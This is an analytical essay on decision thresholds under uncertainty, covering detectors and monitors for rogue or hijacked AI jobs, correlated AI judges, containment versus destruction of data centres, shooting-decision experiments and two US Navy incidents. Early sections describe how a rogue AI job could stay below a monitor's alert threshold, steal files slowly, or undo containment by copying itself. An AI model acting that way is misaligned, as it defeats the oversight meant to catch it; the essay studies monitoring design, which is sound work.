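The probability that a flagged job is rogue depends on both how common rogue jobs are and how good the detector is. Suppose 1 job in 10,000 is rogue, and a detector catches 99% of rogue jobs but wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million jobs, 100 are rogue. The detector flags 99 of those and about 9,999 innocent jobs, so only about 1% of flagged jobs are rogue.

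If the company checks the flagged jobs with a second detector that has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes, that detector will flag 98 of the rogue jobs and about 100 of the innocent ones, so a job flagged by both has about a 50% chance of being rogue. A third independent detector would flag 97 rogue jobs and 1 innocent one, which raises the chance to about 99%. One alert is therefore enough to justify a pause, while an attack with a 67% threshold would need alerts from all three detectors.

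The case for pausing on one alert depends heavily on how much each pause costs. Pausing every flagged job costs 9,999 units in needless pauses and prevents 19,800 units of damage. If each pause cost 2 units instead of 1, the company would lose slightly more than it saved.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the same reasoning to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson also looked at research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, and concluded that most people would stop trusting a system long before half of its alarms were false. So a low threshold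 can fail in practice because staff stop responding to alarms, even if the cost calculation favours responding.

Recent detectors for AI agents fall well short of a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors for agents taken over through instructions planted in the material they read. With 2% of sessions hijacked, far more than 1 in 10,000, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Between 3.9% and 11.7% of alerts were true, depending on how many of the innocent sessions resembled attacks. A detector of agent failures in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) caught 63% of failures with a 10% false alarm rate. If 1% of runs failed, only 6% of its alerts would be correct.

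Even an alert that a job may be rogue may not justify pausing it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), the best combination of monitors caught about 45% of misaligned outputs at a 1% false alarm rate. If a detector of rogue jobs did equally well, one alert would raise the probability that a job is rogue from 0.01% to about 0.45%, just under the threshold for pausing.

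Nobody knows the true base rate either. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor had checked tens of millions of internal coding runs by March 2026. It had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. Serious misbehaviour may have been very rare, or the monitor may have missed it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses real cases.

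### Alerts that share a cause

Three alerts give 99% confidence only if the detectors' errors are unrelated. But an innocent job may well trigger all three for the same reason. An overnight backup, for example, copies many files to a remote machine, which almost any detector would flag as theft.

The table uses the same figures of 1 in 10,000, 99% and 1%, but on the assumption that some share of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the other detectors. The detectors still catch or miss real rogue jobs independently.

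| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance the job is rogue after one alert | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 33% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| Half | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| All | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A very small overlap in the causes of false alarms accounts for most of the loss in the alerts' value as evidence. If only 1 false alarm in 100 has a common cause, three alerts are no better than two independent ones, and they no longer justify an attack when the threshold is 67%. Military crews have also mistaken repeated reports for independent evidence.

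AI models that check other AI models are likely to overlap much more than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between the voters' errors. Here *r* was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correlation could be higher or lower when models are spotting rogue jobs, which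 is a different task from judging sentences.

Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and models from the same developer. A defender also cannot find the overlap by looking for disagreement, because *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. The defender needs another kind of evidence. In the case of the overnight backup, phoning the person who started the job would settle the question better than adding a fourth detector.

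### When to wait for more evidence

So far the defender has had to act now or not at all. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing the patient first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and orders the test if it is in between. A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. If a new report could lower the probability that the data centre is hostile from 80% to 75%, but no further, the government has no reason to wait for it, because both figures are above the 67% action threshold.

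Suppose that a conclusive report is on its way. Waiting for it avoids a wrong strike but gives a real threat more time. If *d* is the share of the total harm that the action could have prevented but that happens during the delay, waiting pays when

*(1 − p)W > pdM*

In the data centre example, if *W* and *M* are both 100 units and *p* is 80%, attacking at once has an average loss of 60 units: 20 from the chance of hitting the wrong building and 40 from harm that the attack cannot prevent. Waiting for the report reduces the loss to 40 if the delay does no damage. This advantage disappears once the delay allows a quarter of the total harm to occur.

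One reason for requiring a threat to be imminent before anyone uses force in self-defence is that waiting adds little risk while an attack is still distant, and may bring better evidence. Another is that a person who has only talked about attacking may still decide not to.

The people harmed by waiting can also be different from those harmed by a mistake. A patrol that holds its fire to look again puts itself at risk to avoid wrongly shooting the person in its sights. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that soldiers must accept as much risk as it takes to reach the required certainty, and must hold their fire if they cannot or will not do so.

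Computer security has a similar problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alert is expensive when real intruders are rare, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

Containment changes the calculation because it can stop the harm while investigators work. Suppose the government can cut the data centre's network links at a loss of 1 unit a day, and that this prevents as much harm as destroying the building would. If the inquiry takes a day, the average loss is 41 units instead of 60. Cutting the links remains the better choice for almost three weeks, and if the isolation holds, the government may not need to destroy anything.

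A wrongly paused job can resume, but the pause does more harm each day it lasts, so containing a system without promptly investigating can become a damaging mistake. Containment also fails if the system can undo it or has already copied itself elsewhere. Companies sometimes accept the disruption. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who welcomed the company's decision to take down a popular internal model for more testing, even though this slowed the company's own work.

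### Costs that nobody can measure

A company may know what an hour of lost computing costs, but it can only guess at the damage a rogue job would do. The threshold for pausing a job depends only on the ratio between the two. If the preventable harm is between 50 and 1,000 times the cost of a pause, the threshold is between 2% and 0.1%. The probability that a job is rogue is far above that range when three independent detectors have flagged it, and far below when nobody has. The uncertainty matters for a job with a single alert, because its probability of being rogue, about 1%, falls within the range.

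Averaging estimates from many AI models would not narrow the range much. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.59, because the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. At that correlation, 30 estimates would be worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) suggests instead setting a limit on false alarms and catching as many real cases as possible within it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* similarly recommends choosing the threshold according to how many alerts the staff can handle. This is practical, and a team can check whether it is keeping to the limit. But the choice of limit still involves an unstated judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed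 case. A limit of 50 alerts a day, chosen because that is all the team can review, may have little to do with the danger.

### Stakes so high that any suspicion is enough

As *M* grows, the threshold falls towards zero. Suppose that destroying a data centre by mistake would kill 1,000 people, that a rogue AI would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that the attack would prevent half of those deaths. The threshold is then a probability of about 1 in 4 million, so a government that followed this rule would bomb data centres on the basis of rumours.

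These inputs leave a lot out. If the attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that killed everyone, that would add 8 million expected deaths to *W*, and the threshold would rise to 0.2%. If the AI also had so many copies that destroying one building prevented only a thousandth of the harm, the threshold would be 50%. Two guesses that nobody can check have raised the threshold from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 2. At this scale, the formula is useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but not for justifying an attack.

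In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar has a good objection to avoiding the absurd result by ignoring every probability below some fixed level. Whether a danger counted would depend on how someone chose to describe it. For example, a firefighter who may ignore any danger below 1% could divide "the wind changes" into dozens of slightly different changes, each below 1%, and ignore them all.

It is better to compare destruction with the next-best action than with doing nothing. If isolating the data centre would prevent nearly all the harm that destroying it would, the case for destruction depends only on the small amount of extra harm it would prevent. High stakes then mainly favour early steps that do little harm themselves. But if a rogue job would do more than about 10,000 times as much damage as a needless pause, the threshold for pausing falls below the base rate of 1 in 10,000. The company should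 then pause every job before any detector has raised an alert, which amounts to not running such jobs.

### An enemy who knows the threshold

An attacker who learns what triggers a response can stay just below that threshold. Axelsson noted that an attacker can gradually train a detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal, and repeated the old security lore that the best time to try to get past an alarm is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and may not react. Few researchers test for this. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found only one that included attackers who adapt. Their own experiments also assumed an attacker who does not adapt.

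Adding up evidence over time makes it harder for a rogue AI to stay below the threshold. Suppose an agent does something that is three times as likely from a rogue job as from an innocent one. One such act raises the probability that the job is rogue from 0.01% to 0.03%, far below the 0.5% needed for a pause. Four raise it to 0.8%, if each is independent evidence. The fourth act would therefore justify a pause, but only if the monitor keeps a running total instead of scoring each act separately. Inspecting some jobs at random also helps, because then no behaviour guarantees that a job will escape inspection.

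Staying below the threshold also limits the attacker. A rogue job that can steal only a few files a day to avoid notice does less damage than one that can take everything at once. When the response is destructive, the greater danger may be that an enemy who knows the threshold could fake enough evidence to push an innocent target above it, causing the defender to attack that target.

### Killing an innocent person and failing to save one

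The formula gives equal weight to a death the defender causes and a death the defender fails to prevent. Many philosophers reject this. Lazar, for example, holds that duties not to harm people are more demanding than duties to help them. One way to include this view is to multiply *W* by a weight, much as Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient give extra weight to the harms of treatment. If one life is at stake on each side and killing counts five times as much as failing to save, the threshold rises from 50% to 83%.

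In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that the weight given to killing an innocent person should vary with the strength of the evidence. In one example, a demolition worker named Allie sees a man on a roof who seems to be shooting people in a square. She checks with a telescope, becomes 99% sure, and blows up the building. The man was a photographer with a long lens. In another version, she sees him only dimly and is 20% sure, but blows up the building anyway. The victim is equally innocent in both, but Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him more in the second, because acting on such weak evidence shows more disrespect for his life and leaves his safety more to luck.

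This makes *W* depend on *p*. In Lazar's invented example, killing an innocent person has a cost of 100 if the killer is certain they are innocent, falling steadily to 50 if the killer is certain they are a threat. At even odds the cost is 75, so the expected cost is 37.5, compared with 50 if the cost were always 100. If stopping the threat is worth 100, the threshold falls from 50% to about 44%. Under the principle, reckless killings are therefore worse than careful ones, but killing on good evidence can also become easier to justify. Lazar welcomes this because he thinks a near-absolute ban on killing the innocent would make almost any war or act of self-defence impermissible.

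An absolute ban on killing innocent people would make *W* infinite, so the threshold would be 100% and nobody could fire. If the ban applied only when the killer was certain of the victim's innocence, it would almost never apply. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories that give infinite weight to some reasons may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical once probabilities are involved.

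Haque's minimum of evidence matters most when many lives are at stake. If a man might be about to blow up 100 people and shooting him would save them all, the cost calculation favors shooting once the chance that he is an attacker exceeds about 1%. Counting his death as ten deaths raises that threshold only to 9%, so without a minimum, soldiers could still shoot a man who was 90% likely to be innocent. For targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat, Haque asks for conclusive reasons in all but rare cases.

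Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, opposes fixed minimums, rejecting a standard for killing modelled on the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt" and preferring to build moral duties into decision theory. *Duty and Doubt* also uses the firefighter argument against giving special importance to a probability of 50%. That use of the argument is less convincing, because whether someone is hostile is a single question, and dividing it into smaller possibilities would not change the total probability that the person is innocent. Benbaji (2017), in *The Lesser Evil Dilemma for Sparing Civilians*, criticises Lazar's approach, arguing that the principle about risky killing does not give civilians the robust protection Lazar wants for them.

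Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, keeps a minimum but bases it on the evidence instead of the soldier's beliefs, because relying on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. The evidence must make it more likely than not that the target is a combatant. She argues that requiring a higher probability because killing is worse than letting die counts the same consideration twice. Under her rule, soldiers still could not shoot the man who was 90% likely to be innocent, but they could shoot someone who was 51% likely to be a combatant if enough lives depended on it.

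## Experiments on decisions to shoot or hold fire

An action threshold is only useful if people can apply it under pressure. A soldier may shoot an unarmed man because he mistakes the man's phone for a pistol, or he may fire knowing that he can't tell what the object is. Psychologists have built shooting tasks that can separate these two mistakes, and have tested soldiers and police officers on some of them.

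### Discrimination and readiness to fire

Discrimination is the ability to tell threats from harmless people. Readiness to fire is a person's tendency to shoot whatever is in view. Researchers calculate both from the share of armed targets that a person shoots (*H*) and the share of unarmed targets (*F*). *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, which used a shooting task to measure how people perceive threats, gives the usual formulas:

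*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F))*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means greater readiness to fire. The table compares three invented soldiers.

| Soldier | Armed targets shot | Unarmed targets shot | Discrimination (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
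|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 2.1 | −0.22 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | +0.22 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |

Soldier B shoots half as many unarmed people as A but holds fire on twice as many armed ones. B fires less often but is no better at telling armed people from unarmed ones. An order to be more careful may make A act like B, which is an improvement only if wrong strikes do enough harm compared with missed threats. To make A perform like C, an army has to improve what soldiers can see or how well they interpret it.

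Some studies also analyze how long each decision takes. In the drift diffusion model, a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches the limit for "shoot" or "don't shoot". Researchers can then estimate whether the person leaned toward one choice at the start, how much evidence they required, and how quickly the evidence built up.

### Rewards and warnings

In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) varied the penalty for each kind of mistake. They showed 102 students photographs of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object such as a wallet, and gave them 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". In one block of photographs, a correct decision about an armed man earned 25 points and a wrong one lost 25, while decisions about unarmed men gained or lost only 5. The other block reversed these values.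 By the formula for the action threshold, students should have shot when the chance of a gun exceeded 17% in the first block and 83% in the second.

When the points favoured shooting, the students shot 38.7% of unarmed men and failed to shoot 18.8% of armed ones. When the points favoured restraint, they shot 20.6% of unarmed men and failed to shoot 40.2% of armed ones. These averages give a *d′* of about 1.2 in the first block and 1.1 in the second, so the students told armed men from unarmed ones about equally well in both, and mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other.

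The students also adjusted too little. The same averages imply that they scored about 8 points per photograph, but they would have scored 10 by ignoring the photographs and always pressing the favoured button. Some may have felt that doing so was against the spirit of the task.

In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues gave 51 police officers and 102 students a message before each photograph, much as a dispatcher briefs a patrol. Half the messages warned that the man was armed, and three-quarters of these warnings were correct. Participants shot 14.7% of unarmed men without a warning and 20.2% after a false one. A correct warning reduced failures to shoot armed men from 22.0% to 15.9%.

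Relying on the warning was sensible because it was usually right. The researchers had expected it to make people start with a lean towards shooting, but in the model people started with a slight lean the other way. The warning instead affected how people took in the photograph. Evidence of a gun built up faster when the warning was correct, and evidence of a harmless object built up more slowly when it was false. A lookout who expects a gun and then reports seeing one is therefore not a fully independent second source. Detectors whose false alarms share a cause have the same problem.

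Irrelevant details can have a similar effect. Without advance information, students shot 32% of unarmed Black men and 27% of unarmed White men. That difference was not statistically significant by itself, but in the model, evidence that the object was harmless built up more slowly when the man was Black. Neither students nor officers showed a racial bias when the message had already given the man's race.

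### Speed, poor visibility, fatigue and fear

Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood (2023), in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, found that participants under time pressure needed less information to decide, although they took in information at the same rate and had the same initial bias. In a second experiment, participants confidently judged how threatening an image was after seeing it for 30 milliseconds. A soldier's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to how much the soldier saw.

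In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel used camouflage patterns to decide whether targets were friends or enemies. When the researchers reduced the clarity of the patterns to 65%, participants became worse at telling the two apart and readier to shoot. This is worrying because, under the law's rule on doubt, attackers should hold fire when they cannot tell what a target is. That rule protects civilians, and the harmless targets in this study were friendly troops, but soldiers have at least as much reason not to shoot their own side.

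The same experiment compared the threat of an electric shock with that of a harmless vibration and found no effect on either measure. This is weak evidence about fear in combat, because no participant thought they might die.

Tiredness seems to increase readiness to fire more reliably than it damages discrimination. *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* compared 20 sleep-restricted people with 20 who had slept normally. The average *c* was −0.155 in the tired group and −0.025 in the rested group, a gap less than a third as large as the one between soldiers A and B. Discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups. The rested group was more cautious only towards White targets.

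Physical effort may affect both how well people distinguish targets from non-targets and how readily they respond. Eddy, Hasselquist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Load Carriage and Physical Fatigue on Cognitive Performance*, had ten people walk for two hours, with and without a 40 kg load, while responding to some sounds and ignoring others. With the load, they were worse at telling the two kinds of sound apart and more inclined to respond. The experiment involved no shooting, but infantry often carry heavy loads when deciding whether to shoot.

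### What training changes

The most realistic of these experiments took place in a training building. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) studied 24 US soldiers and Marines on a close-combat course. Each man cleared the building with his own type of service rifle, which fired painful but non-lethal rounds. The building contained an armed attacker, an unarmed person acting aggressively and an unarmed person doing nothing. Both unarmed role players had been told to obey any command.

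Before the training, all 24 men shot the attacker and seven shot at least one unarmed person. Six of those seven shot the aggressive one. After the training, everyone shot the attacker and nobody shot an unarmed person. This looks more like better discrimination than greater reluctance to fire, since some reluctant men might have spared the attacker too. But the attacker may have been so obvious that even a reluctant soldier would have shot him.

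The study also had no comparison group. The men knew from the first test that some of the people inside would be unarmed, and this alone could have made them more careful. The paper reports second-test results for all 24 men, although it also reports that illness kept one of them from completing that test.

In the main exercise of the course, pairs of trainees shot at each other in the open. It lasted 28 minutes on average, and each man took about 69 hits. Immediately afterwards, the men underestimated the exercise's length by about 13 minutes and the number of hits by about 43. Those who had earlier shot an unarmed person underestimated the most. Biggs and colleagues suggest that instructors could use such estimates to find trainees who are likely to shoot the wrong person. They calculated that the odds of a trainee having shot an unarmed person were 93 times higher for each standard deviation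 of underestimation, but the margin of error ran from 1.7 to more than 5,000, which is too wide for an instructor to responsibly fail a trainee on that basis.

More targeted training has also had some success. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* found that people who shot simulated civilians had more trouble stopping a response once it was under way, not simply an "itchy trigger finger". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, participants shot fewer civilians after practising withholding responses, while practice at visual search made no difference. Including the visual search group makes this a better test than a before-and-after comparison. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*,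 then found improvements among police officers who used live ammunition and their own service weapons.

This ability to stop differs slightly from discrimination and readiness to fire. A soldier can recognise a civilian just after his finger has started to move. *Examining cognition in action* tested active-duty US infantry with computer-generated targets in augmented reality. They fired when they should have held back roughly 20–30% of the time, and those who did so more often tended to do worse on a laboratory test of sustained attention.

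General military experience may not be enough to improve decisions to shoot. In *Perception Over Personality in Lethal Force*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) showed trained infantry, recruits and civilians images of people in various postures, with and without weapons. The groups did not differ in how threatening they found the images or in when they chose to shoot. By contrast, the police officers in the experiment on warnings made mistakes on 15.1% of photographs, compared with 21.2% for students, mainly because the officers were better at identifying the objects. Experience may matter more when people have under a second to look. The officers were volunteers and older than the students, so training may not explain the whole gap.

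Martins, an American army lawyer, had already argued in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994) that written rules have little influence once shooting starts, because soldiers fall back on what repetition or powerful experience has taught them. He wanted armies to teach the rules through realistic scenarios instead of relying on legal text. The training experiments fit that argument, but none of them compared soldiers who practised a rule with soldiers who only read it.

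### When a machine disagrees

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily an AI can change someone's mind about a target. Participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol. They said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them at random half the time. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

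| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

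The second experiment repeated the main result with a larger and more varied group. It also showed that the robot's appearance mattered little, since participants changed their identification in 65% of cases even when a plain machine gave the advice in a text box.

Participants who felt unsure were more likely to give way to the robot, which would have been reasonable if it had been good at the task. They believed it was, rating its ability at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9, but the simulation never showed them who had been right. One possible clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. In the first experiment it disagreed on half the images, while an adviser that was right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs, would have disagreed on about a third. Participants who did not know their own accuracy could hardly have noticed that the robot disagreed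 too often for a good adviser.

The robot's agreement also misled participants, raising their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale although its opinion contained no information. When a commander hears that both the operator and the computer are sure, the computer's agreement may add no evidence to the operator's guess.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive an AI's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. Their results give some reason to doubt the first idea, because participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot and still changed it most of the time. More encouragingly, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

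People seem more sceptical of machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. This is consistent with the missile experiment, since people may trust a computer to recognise an image but distrust its ethics, and may follow advice more than they admit. Positive identification is closer to the image task, so the higher rate of deference in the missile experiment is the more relevant warning.

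### Do experts apply a standard in the same way?

Lawyers and officers at a headquarters have more time to decide than a soldier in a doorway, but they may still disagree about what a standard requires. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested this for the legal rule on proportionality by giving the same cases to legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two, and members of the public. Experts and officers, unlike the public, responded well to the facts that should matter. But the experts did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilian deaths were acceptable as a side effect of an attack.

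People might agree more easily about identification than about proportionality, because identification concerns a single fact about the target, while proportionality requires comparing lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. But under the revised American manual, the certainty a commander needs also depends on military advantage and the risks to each side, so people could disagree about identification for some of the same reasons.

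None of these experiments was designed to measure what probability people attach to "reasonable certainty". The missile experiment comes closest, because participants had to choose whether to fire when their average confidence in their first answer was about 55 out of 100. But that scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a score of 55 does not mean a 55% chance of being right. A direct test would give officers the same target file with different probabilities that the target is military, and record the probability at which they start to approve the strike. It could also show whether officers who use the same phrase have similar probabilities in mind.

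People might not follow even a clear numerical standard of certainty. Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony (2021), in *When the response does not match the threat*, asked participants to rate how threatening people in images looked and, separately, to decide whether to shoot. The ratings predicted the decisions very well across all the images, but poorly for the ambiguous ones, where a standard of certainty is supposed to help. For those images, participants appeared to follow additional rules of their own.

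### How far the results apply to combat

Participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die. Holbrook and colleagues reminded people that mistakes could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously, but the researchers state that it does not resemble real military identification. Realistic equipment only partly solves this lack of realism. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers fired real rifles on a US Army range, but their targets were dark green silhouettes. Many of the samples are also too small to give precise estimates, especially the groups of 10, 24 and 40.

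Most of the tasks test whether people can see a weapon, which is only part of identifying a target. *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress* used a US Army simulator in which anyone holding a black pistol was a foe. In war, a farmer may carry a rifle and an enemy officer may carry a phone. The participants also decided alone, while a real identification may pass through a sensor operator, an analyst and a commander.

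Biggs warns in *Applying inhibitory control theories to shoot/don't-shoot decisions* that laboratory tasks in which people either respond or hold back contain hidden assumptions about the use of force. A soldier can often shout a warning, take cover or wait for a better view, but these tasks leave out those options. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how often soldiers who have them would shoot the wrong person.

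The mix of targets matters too. Half of the men in the photographs were harmless, as were two of the three people in the training building. Harmless people may be much rarer in a battle between uniformed armies and much more common at a checkpoint. If soldier A kept shooting 90% of armed people and 20% of unarmed ones, about 18% of those shot would be unarmed where half of the people encountered were armed, about 2% where nine in ten were armed, and about 96% where only one in a hundred was. Real soldiers would probably fire less readily where threats were rare, but the students who adjusted too little when the points changed give some reason to doubt that soldiers would adjust enough.

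## Accident inquiries into wrong strikes and missed threats

The crews of two American warships made opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, when both countries were attacking merchant ships in waters that the US Navy patrolled. On 17 May 1987, the crew of USS Stark held fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of them. On 3 July 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Official inquiries reconstructed each incident almost minute by minute, so we can compare what the instruments showed with what the crews believed.

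### USS Stark held its fire

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry into the attack on Stark. The US Navy (2018) released a copy of his report with the opinions blacked out but most of the findings of fact left in.

Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, had the authority to fire first. The rules made him responsible for protecting his ship from an attack or the imminent threat of one, and they included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They also required the crew to radio any potentially hostile aircraft, ask for its identity and intentions, and keep asking until they got a satisfactory answer or a warning became appropriate. If the radio failed, the crew had to attract the pilot's attention some other way. At a briefing that February, staff officers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one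 was a significant danger.

An American radar aircraft had been tracking the Iraqi jet for about an hour before the attack. At about 20:15 Brindel told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who ran the ship's sensors and weapons in his absence, to watch the jet closely. Stark's own radar picked it up at 20:58. The account of what happened next comes from Sharp's findings and an analysis by the US Naval Institute, a naval association.

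| Time | The Iraqi jet | USS Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | Its radar briefly locks on to the ship | An operator tells Moncrief that the jet will pass within 4 nautical miles |
| 21:03 | 43 nautical miles away | The operator asks to send the standard warning, and Moncrief answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Launches its first missile | Moncrief notices the turn and sends for Brindel, who is in neither of the places the crew tries |
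| 21:08 | Launches its second missile | The operator twice radios the jet to ask who it is |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit | The ship locks a weapons radar on to the jet and never fires |

Moncrief and his team were so sure the jet would fly past that they had begun collecting data for the report a ship had to file after warning an aircraft. Their assumption was reasonable, because a captain who shot down every Iraqi jet that came near would have been wrong almost every time. According to the US Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 of these missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them an American warship. Iraqi aircraft flew over American ships every day, and Iraq was close to being an ally.

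But the same record was no reason to refuse a radio call. If harms are weighted by their probability, a step that does almost no harm is worth taking even when the chance of an attack is tiny. Moncrief's team seems to have treated a low probability as a reason to do nothing, and then missed the turn that should have raised that probability. Three days earlier the destroyer USS Coontz had faced a similar approach. When the jet came within 39 miles, the crew asked it to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship side-on so that its weapons could aim at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that confuse incoming missiles. The jet never turned towards the ship. All of these steps were reversible, and the crew took them without first deciding whether the pilot was hostile.

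Stark would also have been unready to fight even if Moncrief had recognised the attack. One weapons technician had gone to the toilet. Nobody was operating the weapons control console, and when an ensign went to do so, he found the ship's second-in-command sitting in the seat. The automatic gun that might have shot down the missiles was on standby. Brindel thought the ship was at a higher state of readiness than the officers on watch thought it was. An operator had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he later said, it went off too easily and distracted him. Axelsson had found the same reaction among operators in power stations and paper mills.

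Sharp concluded that the rules were good enough for Stark to defend itself without taking the first hit. The US Naval Institute's analysis partly disagrees. It argues that Brindel had the authority to act but nobody expected him to use it, because commanders worried more about mines and the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly aircraft. This may explain why the ship did not fire. It explains the silence on the radio less well, since a request for identification could hardly have embarrassed anyone, and the briefing had told ships they had to make themselves known.

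From the Iraqi side, the attack on Stark was a wrong strike. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the pilot felt sure his target was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq considered any ship hostile. American tracking data showed Stark at least 10 nautical miles outside that zone. The pilot had mistaken the ship's location and used it as proof of which side the ship was on.

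### The rules and warnings change

The rules did not change at once. Four days after the attack, The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) quoted Admiral Bernsen as saying that ships were on heightened alert under the same rules. "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately", he said. Three changes followed before Vincennes fired.

First, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) says the revisions clarified a captain's authority to act on hostile intent and stressed that captains did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Stark's rules had already allowed this, so the summary describes a change of emphasis more than a new permission. The wording may have changed more than the summary suggests, because the department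 deleted nearly all of the 1988 text.

In September 1987 the United States also reissued its notice to pilots. Pilots over the Gulf were to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves, and an aircraft that ignored a request or flew in a threatening way might be attacked. This made it easier for a ship's crew to treat an aircraft's silence as evidence of a threat. The notice could protect only those innocent pilots who were listening, and few airlines changed their routes.

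Obeying a warship could also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988 a British Airways flight near Dubai followed an order from USS Halyburton to turn and nearly collided with another airliner. The local air traffic controllers formally protested, and the American embassy apologised.

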